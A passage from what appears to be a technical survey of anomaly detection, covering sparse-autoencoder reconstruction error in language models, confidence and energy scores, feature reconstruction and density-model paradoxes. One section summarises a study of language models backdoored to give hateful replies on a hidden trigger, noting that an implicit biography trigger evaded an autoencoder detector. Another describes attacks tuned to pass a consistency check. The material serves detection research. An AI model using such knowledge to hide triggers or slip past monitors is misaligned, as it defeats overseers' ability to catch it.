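A large reconstruction error is a useful warning only if errors on ordinary text are reliably small. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that these errors vary systematically. In the middle layers of several language models, a linear formula used the activation alone to predict most of the variation in error size. Larger and smaller SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens. Tokens near the start of a text are easier to rebuild, so the researchers excluded the first 200.

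A threshold set on held-out text can keep the average false positive rate low, but the false alarms will be concentrated in the kinds of passage that SAEs rebuild badly. An operator who mainly works with such passages will see a much higher false positive rate than the average.

The usual measure of an SAE's quality can hide how large its ordinary errors are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance in its activations. However, about 99.9 percent of that variance lay along a single direction, because a few activations are extremely large, often regardless of the text. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, and $u_1$ and $u_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained shares along it and elsewhere, the total unexplained share is

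$$u = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $u_1$ was close to zero. They left 33 percent of the remaining variance unexplained, but with $1-w$ at about 1/890, this added only 0.33/890, or 0.04 percent, to the total. An anomaly that affects the rest of the activation has to stand out against the 33 percent that is ordinarily unexplained there. A disturbance of the dominant direction could affect the total much more, since leaving just 0.1 percent of its variance unexplained would add about as much error as failing to rebuild everything else.

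The error also depends on the SAE's training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same language model, Gemma 2 9B. On clinical text, the specialized SAEs left smaller errors, and the general ones missed patterns that they could have represented. A large error can therefore mean that the text differs from the SAE's training data, even if the language model handles such text well. This complicates Suresh and colleagues' Llama results, because their SAE was trained on chatbot conversations and tested on children's stories.

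### New behaviour from familiar features

An SAE can also rebuild the activations well while the language model behaves abnormally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained language models to give a hateful reply whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. They tested detectors including a variational autoencoder, which represents each activation as a probability distribution before rebuilding it.

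When the trigger was a fixed tag, the autoencoder's AUROC on Gemma 2 2B was 0.544 after 1,024 training examples and 0.956 after 4,096. The first score was close to chance even though the researchers counted only prompts on which the trigger had worked. In a harder version, where the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the AUROC was 0.454, slightly below chance. This is plausibly because language models also infer people's jobs from ordinary text, so the activations contained little that was new.

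Keenan and colleagues' own detector reached 0.982 on the same task. It makes many small random changes to the language model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. If it does not, the model is probably producing its answer in a different way. This takes much more computation than reading activations, so the researchers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation, but that would not help with anomalies the first detector misses.

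It is harder to predict how a detector will respond to new combinations of familiar concepts. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained SAEs on artificial data in which some concepts never occurred together, then tested them on the missing combinations. The SAEs often failed to identify which concepts were active, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Such an SAE might need extra features to rebuild a new combination, or might rebuild it badly, and a detector could use either sign. But it might also rebuild the activation accurately from the wrong features, and then the reconstruction error would not show that the input was unusual.

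## Compared with detectors that read the model's confidence

Researchers usually compare new detectors with confidence-based ones, which use the output that the main model produces anyway. An auxiliary task is worth the extra computation only if it detects unfamiliar inputs that confidence-based detectors miss.

### Four confidence scores

A classifier's last layer produces one raw output, or logit, for each class. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_C$, softmax turns them into the probabilities

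$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the simplest anomaly score is $-\max_k p_k$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found this score useful even though the probabilities themselves were misleading. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 percent. Real digits usually got an even higher one, so the AUROC was still 0.90.

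ODIN, a method from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes this score in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, for example 1,000, before applying softmax. It also shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability $S(x;T)$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

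The shift tends to raise the top probability more for normal images than for anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and the threshold set to pass 95 percent of normal images, ODIN cut the share of missed anomalies from 34.7 to 4.3 percent on patches of Tiny ImageNet photographs. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and whole Tiny ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of those patches, the share fell only from 82.2 to 44.3 percent. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each anomalous collection, which a real operator would not have, although they report that the choice of anomalies hardly mattered.

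The energy score measures the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

A low top probability or a high energy indicates an anomaly. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table compares the scores for a three-class classifier.

| Logits | Top probability | Top probability, $T$ = 1,000 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
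| (10, 8, −8) | 0.881 | 0.3356 | −10.13 |
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | 0.3344 | −10.01 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 0.3344 | −5.01 |

Ordinary softmax makes the input with logits (10, 8, −8) look the least familiar, because its two largest logits are close. At a high temperature, all the classes count about equally, so the very low last logit makes the same input look the most familiar. Energy makes (5, 0, 0) look the least familiar, because none of its logits is large.

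Ensemble disagreement compares the predictions of the networks in a deep ensemble. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of their $M$ predicted distributions $p_m$, and $H$ the entropy. The disagreement is

$$D(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5, $D$ is 0. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", their average prediction is the same, but $D$ is log 2 (about 0.69). Disagreement can therefore distinguish an ambiguous image from one that the training data left undetermined. RND does much the same with one predictor, since its copying error matches the variance of an ensemble when the networks are very wide.

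### A decoder attached to a classifier

Hendrycks and Gimpel also made an early direct comparison between confidence and an auxiliary task. They built the detector in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on normal data together with a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the classifier's hidden units.
2. Freeze both, and compute the squared difference between each input and its rebuilt version.
3. Train a few extra layers, the "abnormality module", to tell clean training examples from artificially distorted ones.

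For speech, the main task was to recognize the sound in a short stretch of a recording. The researchers trained the module with artificial noise and tested it with recordings of real background noise. For handwritten digits, they trained it on blurred, rotated and noisy digits and tested it on inputs including letters, photographs and random noise.

| AUROC | Top probability | Decoder and module |
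|---|---|---|
| Speech with restaurant noise | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Speech with car noise | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Speech with background chatter | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Chinese speech | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Average of nine speech tests | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Average of five tests with digits as normal data | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The noise barely raised the classifier's error rate, from 29.7 percent on clean speech to 30.4 percent on distorted speech, so there was little reason to expect its confidence to fall. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a different speech network, whose errors more than doubled in the noise. Its top probability alone gave an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of noise. Confidence was a good detector when the noise harmed the main task, while the decoder and module also detected noise that did little harm. An operator who only wants to know about errors might count many of those extra alarms as false.

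The comparison favours the decoder because the module learned from distorted examples, while the softmax score used none. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared softmax only with the complete system, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from failure to rebuild the input.

### A clear label for an unfamiliar input

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better confidence scores cannot solve the underlying problem. Confidence measures how clearly one known label fits an input compared with the others, not whether the input belongs to any known class. A classifier of cats and dogs learns only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane has one of the features that indicate a cat, the classifier may confidently call it a cat.

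In one experiment, a small network was trained to distinguish cars from trucks. It labelled photographs of dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

A classifier can also have low confidence on normal images. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, each with its own valid label, so a good classifier should be uncertain which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as normal data and images from new classes as anomalies, confidence scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

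Detectors that use a classifier's features instead of its output have a related weakness, because those features may not separate anomalies from the training classes. The researchers trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and used dogs as anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance between the features of a new image and those of the training images gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely.

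These are small, deliberately awkward examples, but the problem also occurs in large networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers of ImageNet photographs on three collections of anomalous images. With the threshold set to pass 95 percent of normal images, detectors using the top probability missed 66.5 percent of anomalies on average. A standard ResNet-50 missed 71 percent, and a much larger network pretrained on images from the internet missed 50 percent. Scale helps, though the larger network's pretraining data may have included some of the supposedly unfamiliar content.

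Li and colleagues considered several remedies:

- **Adding an "other" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training for low confidence on a collection of other images.** This improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes in an altered form, such as blurred photographs.
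- **Measuring disagreement.** As normal data accumulate, the range of models that fit them shrinks, so disagreement falls even on unfamiliar inputs. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

The argument about disagreement is convincing for the simple model in that test, a single layer on top of fixed features, but weaker for ensembles of whole networks. Even unlimited normal data may not determine what a flexible network does on inputs far from that data, so differently initialized networks can still disagree there.

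### The same objection to auxiliary tasks

Failure at an auxiliary task is no more direct a sign of unfamiliarity than low confidence. It shows that the task was hard for the model on that input. A photograph of a ball is hard to orient even if the training data are full of balls, and a language model can fail to repeat a secret key because a document is long, even if nobody has tampered with the document. A model can also succeed on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues added noise to close-up pictures of textures and found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. The model's denoising loss was a poor detector for textures but worked fairly well for photographs of plants and animals.

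An auxiliary task can require a network to keep information that the main task discards. For example, a network can distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without using the shape of a muzzle, but it needs that shape to reconstruct the picture.

This advantage depends on what the program compares. Suppose a classifier produces the same features for a dog and a cat. A decoder working from those features will draw the same animal for both. If it draws a cat, comparing the drawing with the dog's original photograph will show that they differ. A detector that tries to rebuild the features themselves will give both animals the same score, because it receives nothing that distinguishes them. The same is true of RND when it works on the output of a trained encoder, as in Römer and colleagues' robots.

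The two signals can disagree in either direction, which gives four cases:

| | Main model confident | Main model uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear photograph of a truck. Neither approach should flag it, so if the label is wrong, both miss the error. | A photograph showing both a car and a truck. Confidence flags it. An auxiliary task such as rebuilding the image should succeed. |
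| **Unfamiliar input** | A dog labelled as a truck. Confidence misses it. An auxiliary task catches it if the model fails at the task. | A dog that fits no label well. Confidence flags it, and an auxiliary task may do so too. |

Whether the alarm in the upper right cell is false depends on the detector's purpose. Li and colleagues count it as a mistake because the photograph comes from the same source as the training data. Ferreira and colleagues judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, so for them a doubtful label is a good reason for an alarm.

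An operator can cover all the cells except the upper left by flagging an input if either score exceeds its threshold. If each detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent, the combined rate is at most 2 percent. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds, as the robot monitor FIPER does, reduces false alarms but misses the confidently labelled dog.

Another option is to add the scores together, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when rotation improved on softmax. *VOLTA* (2026) describes SIRC, a method that supplements softmax confidence with other information and consistently matches or beats the top probability alone. Li and colleagues had less success with a simple sum of the top probability and the Mahalanobis distance. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on plants and animals or on new ImageNet classes.

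### What confidence leaves out

One reason to combine the approaches is that scores computed from a classifier's logits don't reflect every change in its features. The classifier computes the logits by multiplying a list of features $h$ by a weight matrix. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its logits can depend on at most 1,000 directions in the space of features. Changes in the remaining 1,048 or more directions leave the logits unchanged.

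Suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features. The inputs (4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 5) both have the logits (4, 0), so they have the same top probability, 0.98, and the same energy. If the third feature is always 0 in normal data, a detector trained to rebuild all three features from the first two will output (4, 0, 0) for both inputs. Its error is 0 for the normal input and 5 for the anomaly.

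Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turn this into a detector without using any training data. They find the main directions in the classifier's weight matrix, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and rebuild the features from those directions alone. If the features are scaled to length 1, the squared error is

$$\lVert h - hUU^T\rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert hU\rVert^2.$$

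The correct answer is the original list of features, so this is an auxiliary task, although no network trains on it. The table compares it with two confidence scores from the same classifiers, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Top probability | Energy | Feature reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | Plants and animals | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
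| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.623 | 0.704 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.848 | 0.832 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.722 | 0.753 |

Reconstruction has the highest AUROC in every row, but the margin on near anomalies is small. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and a threshold that passes 95 percent of it, reconstruction missed 87.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images, while the top probability missed 85.8 percent. The ImageNet-O result is also weaker evidence for reconstruction than it appears, because the images in that collection were selected for being confidently mislabeled by a classifier.

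### Twenty-two scores on the same networks

The most systematic comparison is *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). It compares 22 scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. One set of classifiers used VGG-13, an older type of image network, trained from scratch in three ways. The other used vision transformers pretrained on a larger dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped the anomalies as near, middle or far by their distance from the normal data in the features of a separate network, CLIP.

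One of the scores is the reconstruction error from principal components. It applies Pomerleau's analysis of ALVINN to a classifier's features instead of pixels. The score compares a new image's features $h$ with $\hat{h}$, the version rebuilt from the main directions of the training features:

$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Dividing the error by the length of $h$ matters because normal images tend to have longer feature vectors, which would otherwise make their errors larger than expected for familiar inputs. Kernel PCA, a nonlinear version, transforms the features before finding the directions.

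Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores by how well they kept errors and anomalies out of the predictions that an operator would accept. They then used statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best. The table lists the scores that were most often in this top group:

| To be detected | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Vision transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
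| Wrong labels on normal images | Softmax scores | Softmax scores |
| Near anomalies | Energy and the largest logit | No clear winner, but reconstruction error is sometimes in the top group |
| Anomalies at a middle distance | Energy, the angle between features and class weights, and the distance to decision boundaries | Kernel PCA reconstruction error, on three of the four datasets |
| Far anomalies | The angle, the distance to decision boundaries, and similarity to training images | Scores based on the part of the features that reconstruction leaves out, and pNML |

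The last score, pNML, estimates how easily the classifier could learn to give the input a different label.

Confidence was best at detecting ordinary mistakes with both types of network, and near anomalies with VGG-13. Reconstruction did best on the pretrained transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this to how tightly each class's features cluster. In VGG-13, the features clustered tightly around the class average, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weights for that class. The mismatch between averages and weights measured 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. A pretrained network probably keeps many features that its new classes don't need. These features have little effect on the logits, but reconstruction can use them.

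The VGG-13 networks had no pretraining, so the comparison cannot show whether reconstruction worked better because of the transformers' design or their pretraining. The normal data were also all small images. On 47 larger ImageNet networks, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses neither confidence nor reconstruction, came first most often, in 34 percent of cases.

The main model's answer can also make the auxiliary task harder. The program can find a separate set of directions for each class, rather than one set for all the training images, and rebuild a new image's features using the set for the predicted class. To go undetected, an anomaly then has to fit the label the classifier gave it. This improved detection by reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons on VGG-13 and in 26 of 32 on the transformers.

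### Predicting errors at the main task

Confidence has an obvious advantage in predicting errors, because it comes from the same computation as the answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top probability to separate wrong predictions from right ones on normal test data, with these results:

| Main task | Error rate | Average top probability when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
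| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| Positive or negative film review | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |

An auxiliary task can predict the main task's errors only if the same inputs are hard for both. This is plausible for unfamiliar inputs, but the link is weak for familiar ones because a network may perfectly reconstruct an ambiguous photograph. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite an earlier medical imaging benchmark in which no other score beat the model's top probability across all sources of failure.

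A network that outputs a single steering angle has no softmax probabilities, so developers have to estimate its uncertainty another way. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used an autoencoder's reconstruction error in a driving simulator with added rain, snow and darkness. This method predicted 77 percent of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent in normal conditions. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a small ensemble detected most failures in simulated driving with no false alarms. The studies were separate, so they do not establish that the ensemble is better, but the ensemble's results show that confidence can also be used to detect failures in a task without classes.

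### Cost and retraining

Confidence is also the cheapest option, unless it requires an ensemble. The table leaves out the threshold, which every detector needs:

| Detector | Preparation | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability or energy | None | Almost none |
| ODIN | Choose two settings | A gradient computation and a second run of the model |
| Ensemble disagreement | Train several models | Run the additional models |
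| Feature reconstruction from the classifier's weights | Find the main directions once | Two matrix multiplications at most |
| Feature reconstruction from principal components | Collect training features and fit the components | Two matrix multiplications at most |
| Random network distillation | Train a predictor | Run the predictor and the target |
| Repair by a diffusion model | Train a diffusion model | From hundreds to thousands of runs for some methods |

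In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's experiments, fitting the ordinary or kernel principal components took about 20 minutes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The method that uses only the classifier's weights avoids this step, and it suits systems whose training data are private. None of the methods in the table requires changing the main model, although ensemble disagreement requires training more copies of it. An auxiliary task that shares hidden units with the main task, as in ALVINN, usually has to be part of the original training.

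### When an attacker raises the confidence

Confidence is a poor defence against deliberately altered inputs, because an attack that pushes the classifier towards a wrong label often also makes it more confident. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this on a mixture of clean and attacked images. At one attack strength, the top probability separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.32, which means that wrong predictions usually had higher confidence than right ones.

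A second check, which measures whether the classifier keeps its answer when a program makes small changes to the image, reached an AUROC of 0.87. This amounts to an auxiliary task whose correct answer is the original label. But when the attacker also optimized the images to pass this check, its AUROC fell to 0.09, and to 0.05 for a stronger attack, because the attacked images had become more stable than clean ones. However, the more weight the attack put on stability, the less often it changed the label.

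## Compared with detectors that estimate probability density

A density-based detector needs only a model $p(x)$ of the normal data, without an auxiliary task. Bishop proposed this kind of detector for neural networks in 1994, but for a long time nobody could model photographs well enough to use it on them. Later models were good enough, but they often gave anomalies a higher density than normal images.

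Some of these models come close to performing an auxiliary task. An autoregressive model predicts each value in an image from the values before it, so its anomaly score is a sum of prediction losses:

$$-\log p(x) = \sum_i -\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The correct answers come from the image itself. Every prediction is easy in a smooth image, even one unlike the training data, so a model can overgeneralize on this task too.

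### House numbers with a higher density than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested a model called Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Glow converts an image into random-looking numbers through reversible steps, which makes it possible to compute the image's exact density. They measured bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

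| Training data | New images of the same kind | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A typical image of a house number therefore has a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical new photograph from CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per value.

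The problem was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not help. Two other types of density model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Autoencoders showed the same asymmetry.

### Explanations for the paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation is that the pixel values of house numbers have a similar mean to those of CIFAR-10 photographs but a lower variance. Suppose a model treats each pixel as a Gaussian with variance 1. If images have the same mean but a variance of 0.8, their pixel values lie closer to the mean on average, so their average log density is higher by 0.1 per pixel. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever the model's weights.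 Making images greyer also raised their density, as the formula implies.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that the models they tested tended to assign higher density to simpler images. They compressed images from 12 collections as PNG files and compared the file sizes with the log densities from models trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was −0.94 for Glow and −0.96 for an autoregressive model. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging the pixels over larger and larger blocks, the density rose steadily.

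Local pixel statistics can account for this link. Neighbouring pixels have similar values in almost any picture, and a model that learns this pattern will assign a high density to smooth images of any subject. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that the density of clothing and digit images depended mostly on their empty background. The share of black pixels correlated at 0.85 with the log density.

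Caterini (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, splits the average score into two parts. If the anomalies come from a distribution $q$, then

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the anomalies are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ measures how badly the model fits them. Both can be roughly estimated from Nalisnick and colleagues' figures. Encoding new house numbers takes 2.057 bits with a Glow model trained on house numbers, which approximates their entropy. It takes 2.389 bits with the CIFAR-10 model, so the poor fit adds about 0.33 bits. But CIFAR-10 photographs take 3.464 bits even with their own model, about 1.41 bits more than house numbers take with theirs, and this difference outweighs the poor fit. Javid and colleagues split the denoising error of a diffusion model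 in a similar way.

### Are the models wrong?

One view is that some anomalies have high density even under a perfect model. A Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and variance 1 in each has its highest density at the centre, but samples almost never fall there. Their squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, which consists of points whose log density is close to the average. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the observation that a model's typical set and its region of highest density may not coincide. On this view, a detector should flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

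Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. They think it implausible that the process behind CIFAR-10 would produce images of house numbers, which would make their true density zero. A model can get this wrong and still do very well on the usual measures. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 100 possible anomalies. If a model spreads one ten-thousandth of the total probability evenly over the anomalies, each anomaly gets a probability of one in a million, and each normal image gets slightly less. The average loss on normal images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, and the model still generates a normal image 9,999 times out of 10,000.

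Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Among long sequences of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, the all-heads sequence is the most likely, but it is not in the typical set. Replacing one typical sequence with it gives a set of the same size with slightly higher total probability, so small size and high probability alone cannot justify preferring the typical set.

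Experiments cannot settle which of the two views is correct, because the true density of photographs is unknown. Under either view, an operator cannot rely on a low density to indicate an anomaly or a high density to indicate a normal input.

### Repairs

Ren and colleagues compare two models. One learns from normal data, and the other, the background model, learns from copies in which a program has replaced some values at random, typically 10 to 20 percent of them. The replacements destroy the shapes of objects but leave general properties such as the amount of background. The normality score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

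$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}.$$

Anything both models have learned cancels out. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using other anomalies, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 images. They also tested the method on bacterial DNA, with recently discovered types as anomalies. The AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755 in that test, while the best other method they tried reached 0.697.

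Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background model. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension, and $-\log_2 p(x)$ is in the same units, the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

An image scores high if the density model needs many more bits for it than a general-purpose compressor would.

A typicality test flags an input if its log density is far from the average in either direction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes this kind of test. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version on single images, alongside their own score, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10:

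| Anomalies (AUROC) | Low density | Compressed size alone | Typicality | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

Typicality works when the density is far too high, but it is worse than chance on faces, whose densities lie near the normal average. The last column is somewhat too favourable because Serrà and colleagues compared anomalies with the model's training images. Even new CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 in that comparison, which makes the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 less impressive. With an autoregressive model in place of Glow, the CIFAR-100 figure was only 0.535.

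The correction also depends on the compressor. For clothing against handwritten digits, Glow's AUROC was 0.997 with one compressor, 0.841 with another and 0.493 with a third. *Resultant* (2024) points out that subtracting complexity makes detection worse when the normal data are simpler than the anomalies. For example, in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), a variational autoencoder trained on clothing detected random noise perfectly from density alone, but its AUROC fell to 0.490 with the complexity correction.

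Another fix is to train the density model on examples of anomalies. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) adds a loss that pushes the log density of images from a large, varied collection below that of normal images. Zhang and colleagues found that a model can learn to give anomalies a low density while keeping the density of normal images high. So suitable models exist, but training on normal data alone does not produce them.

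### Reconstruction error as one part of a density

For a linear model, the link between reconstruction error and density is exact. Probabilistic principal component analysis fits a Gaussian to the data. It learns a separate variance $\lambda_k$ for each of the $N$ principal components it keeps, and one shared variance $\sigma^2$ for all the directions that an autoencoder would discard. For centred data,

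$$-\log p(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{(x\cdot v_k)^2}{\lambda_k} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{k=N+1}^{d}(x\cdot v_k)^2\right] + \text{a constant}.$$

The first sum is the distance along the data, called the D-statistic in quality control, and the second is the squared reconstruction error. The whole bracket is the squared standardised distance.

Suppose two-pixel images have a variance of 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.25 across it:

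| Input | Distance along the data | Distance across the data | Squared standardised distance | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), normal | 8/4 = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, −3), anomaly | 0 | 18/0.25 = 72 | 72 | 18 |
| (30, 30), anomaly | 1,800/4 = 450 | 0 | 450 | 0 |

About 99 percent of normal inputs have a squared standardised distance below 9.2, so the density reveals both anomalies. Reconstruction error ranks inputs as a density model with infinite variance along the diagonal would, so every position on the diagonal is equally normal. This can be useful if normal inputs may drift along the diagonal after training, for instance because the light gets brighter.

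The extra term does not resolve the house-number paradox. Both methods give the average image, (0, 0), the best possible score, even if no normal image looks like it. Single-colour images also get better scores for the same reason.

### What a denoiser measures

A denoiser is related to the slope of the log density rather than its height. Let $y = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ be an image with Gaussian noise added, and $p_\sigma(y)$ the density of such noisy images. The denoiser with the lowest expected squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have led to $y$, weighted by their probability. Differentiating

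$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,x,\,\sigma^2 I)\,dx$$

brings down a factor of $(x-y)/\sigma^2$ inside the integral. Dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the integral into an average over the possible clean images, which gives Tweedie's formula:

$$\hat{x}(y) - y = \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y).$$

The correction points uphill, towards more probable images, and its length is proportional to the slope.

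A lower density does not always mean a steeper slope. In the two-pixel example with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the ideal denoiser's correction has a length of 1.21 for the anomaly (3, −3) but only 1.03 for the anomaly (30, 30), although (30, 30) has a far lower density. This is because the density falls more gently along the diagonal than across it.

The slope of the log density can even shrink with distance. If the density falls as $1/r^2$ at a distance $r$ from the centre, the slope is $2/r$. It falls from 0.2 at a distance of 10 to 0.02 at a distance of 100, where the density is 100 times lower than at 10. The slope is also zero exactly halfway between two equal groups of normal images, although the noise that a detector adds usually moves the input off such a point.

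Detectors that repair images compare the result with the original $x$, not with the noisy version. Their error is

$$\hat{x}(y) - x = \sigma\varepsilon + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y).$$

If the slope is close to zero, the denoiser returns the noisy image almost unchanged, so the error is about as large as the added noise, however far the input is from the data. If the correction cancels the noise, the error is smaller. An ideal denoiser cancels noise well only on images like its training data, but a trained network's corrections on other images are a by-product of what it has learned. For example, a network that has learned to smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels can remove the noise from an image of a house number even if its training data contained no house numbers.

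With suitable weights, a diffusion model's squared denoising errors at all noise levels add up to an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$, apart from a constant. Averaging squared errors over many levels therefore comes close to estimating the density, and can likewise score unfamiliar inputs as more normal than familiar ones. This helps explain why Graham and colleagues' repair method did worse than chance on house numbers when it used squared error.

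### Density depends on the encoding

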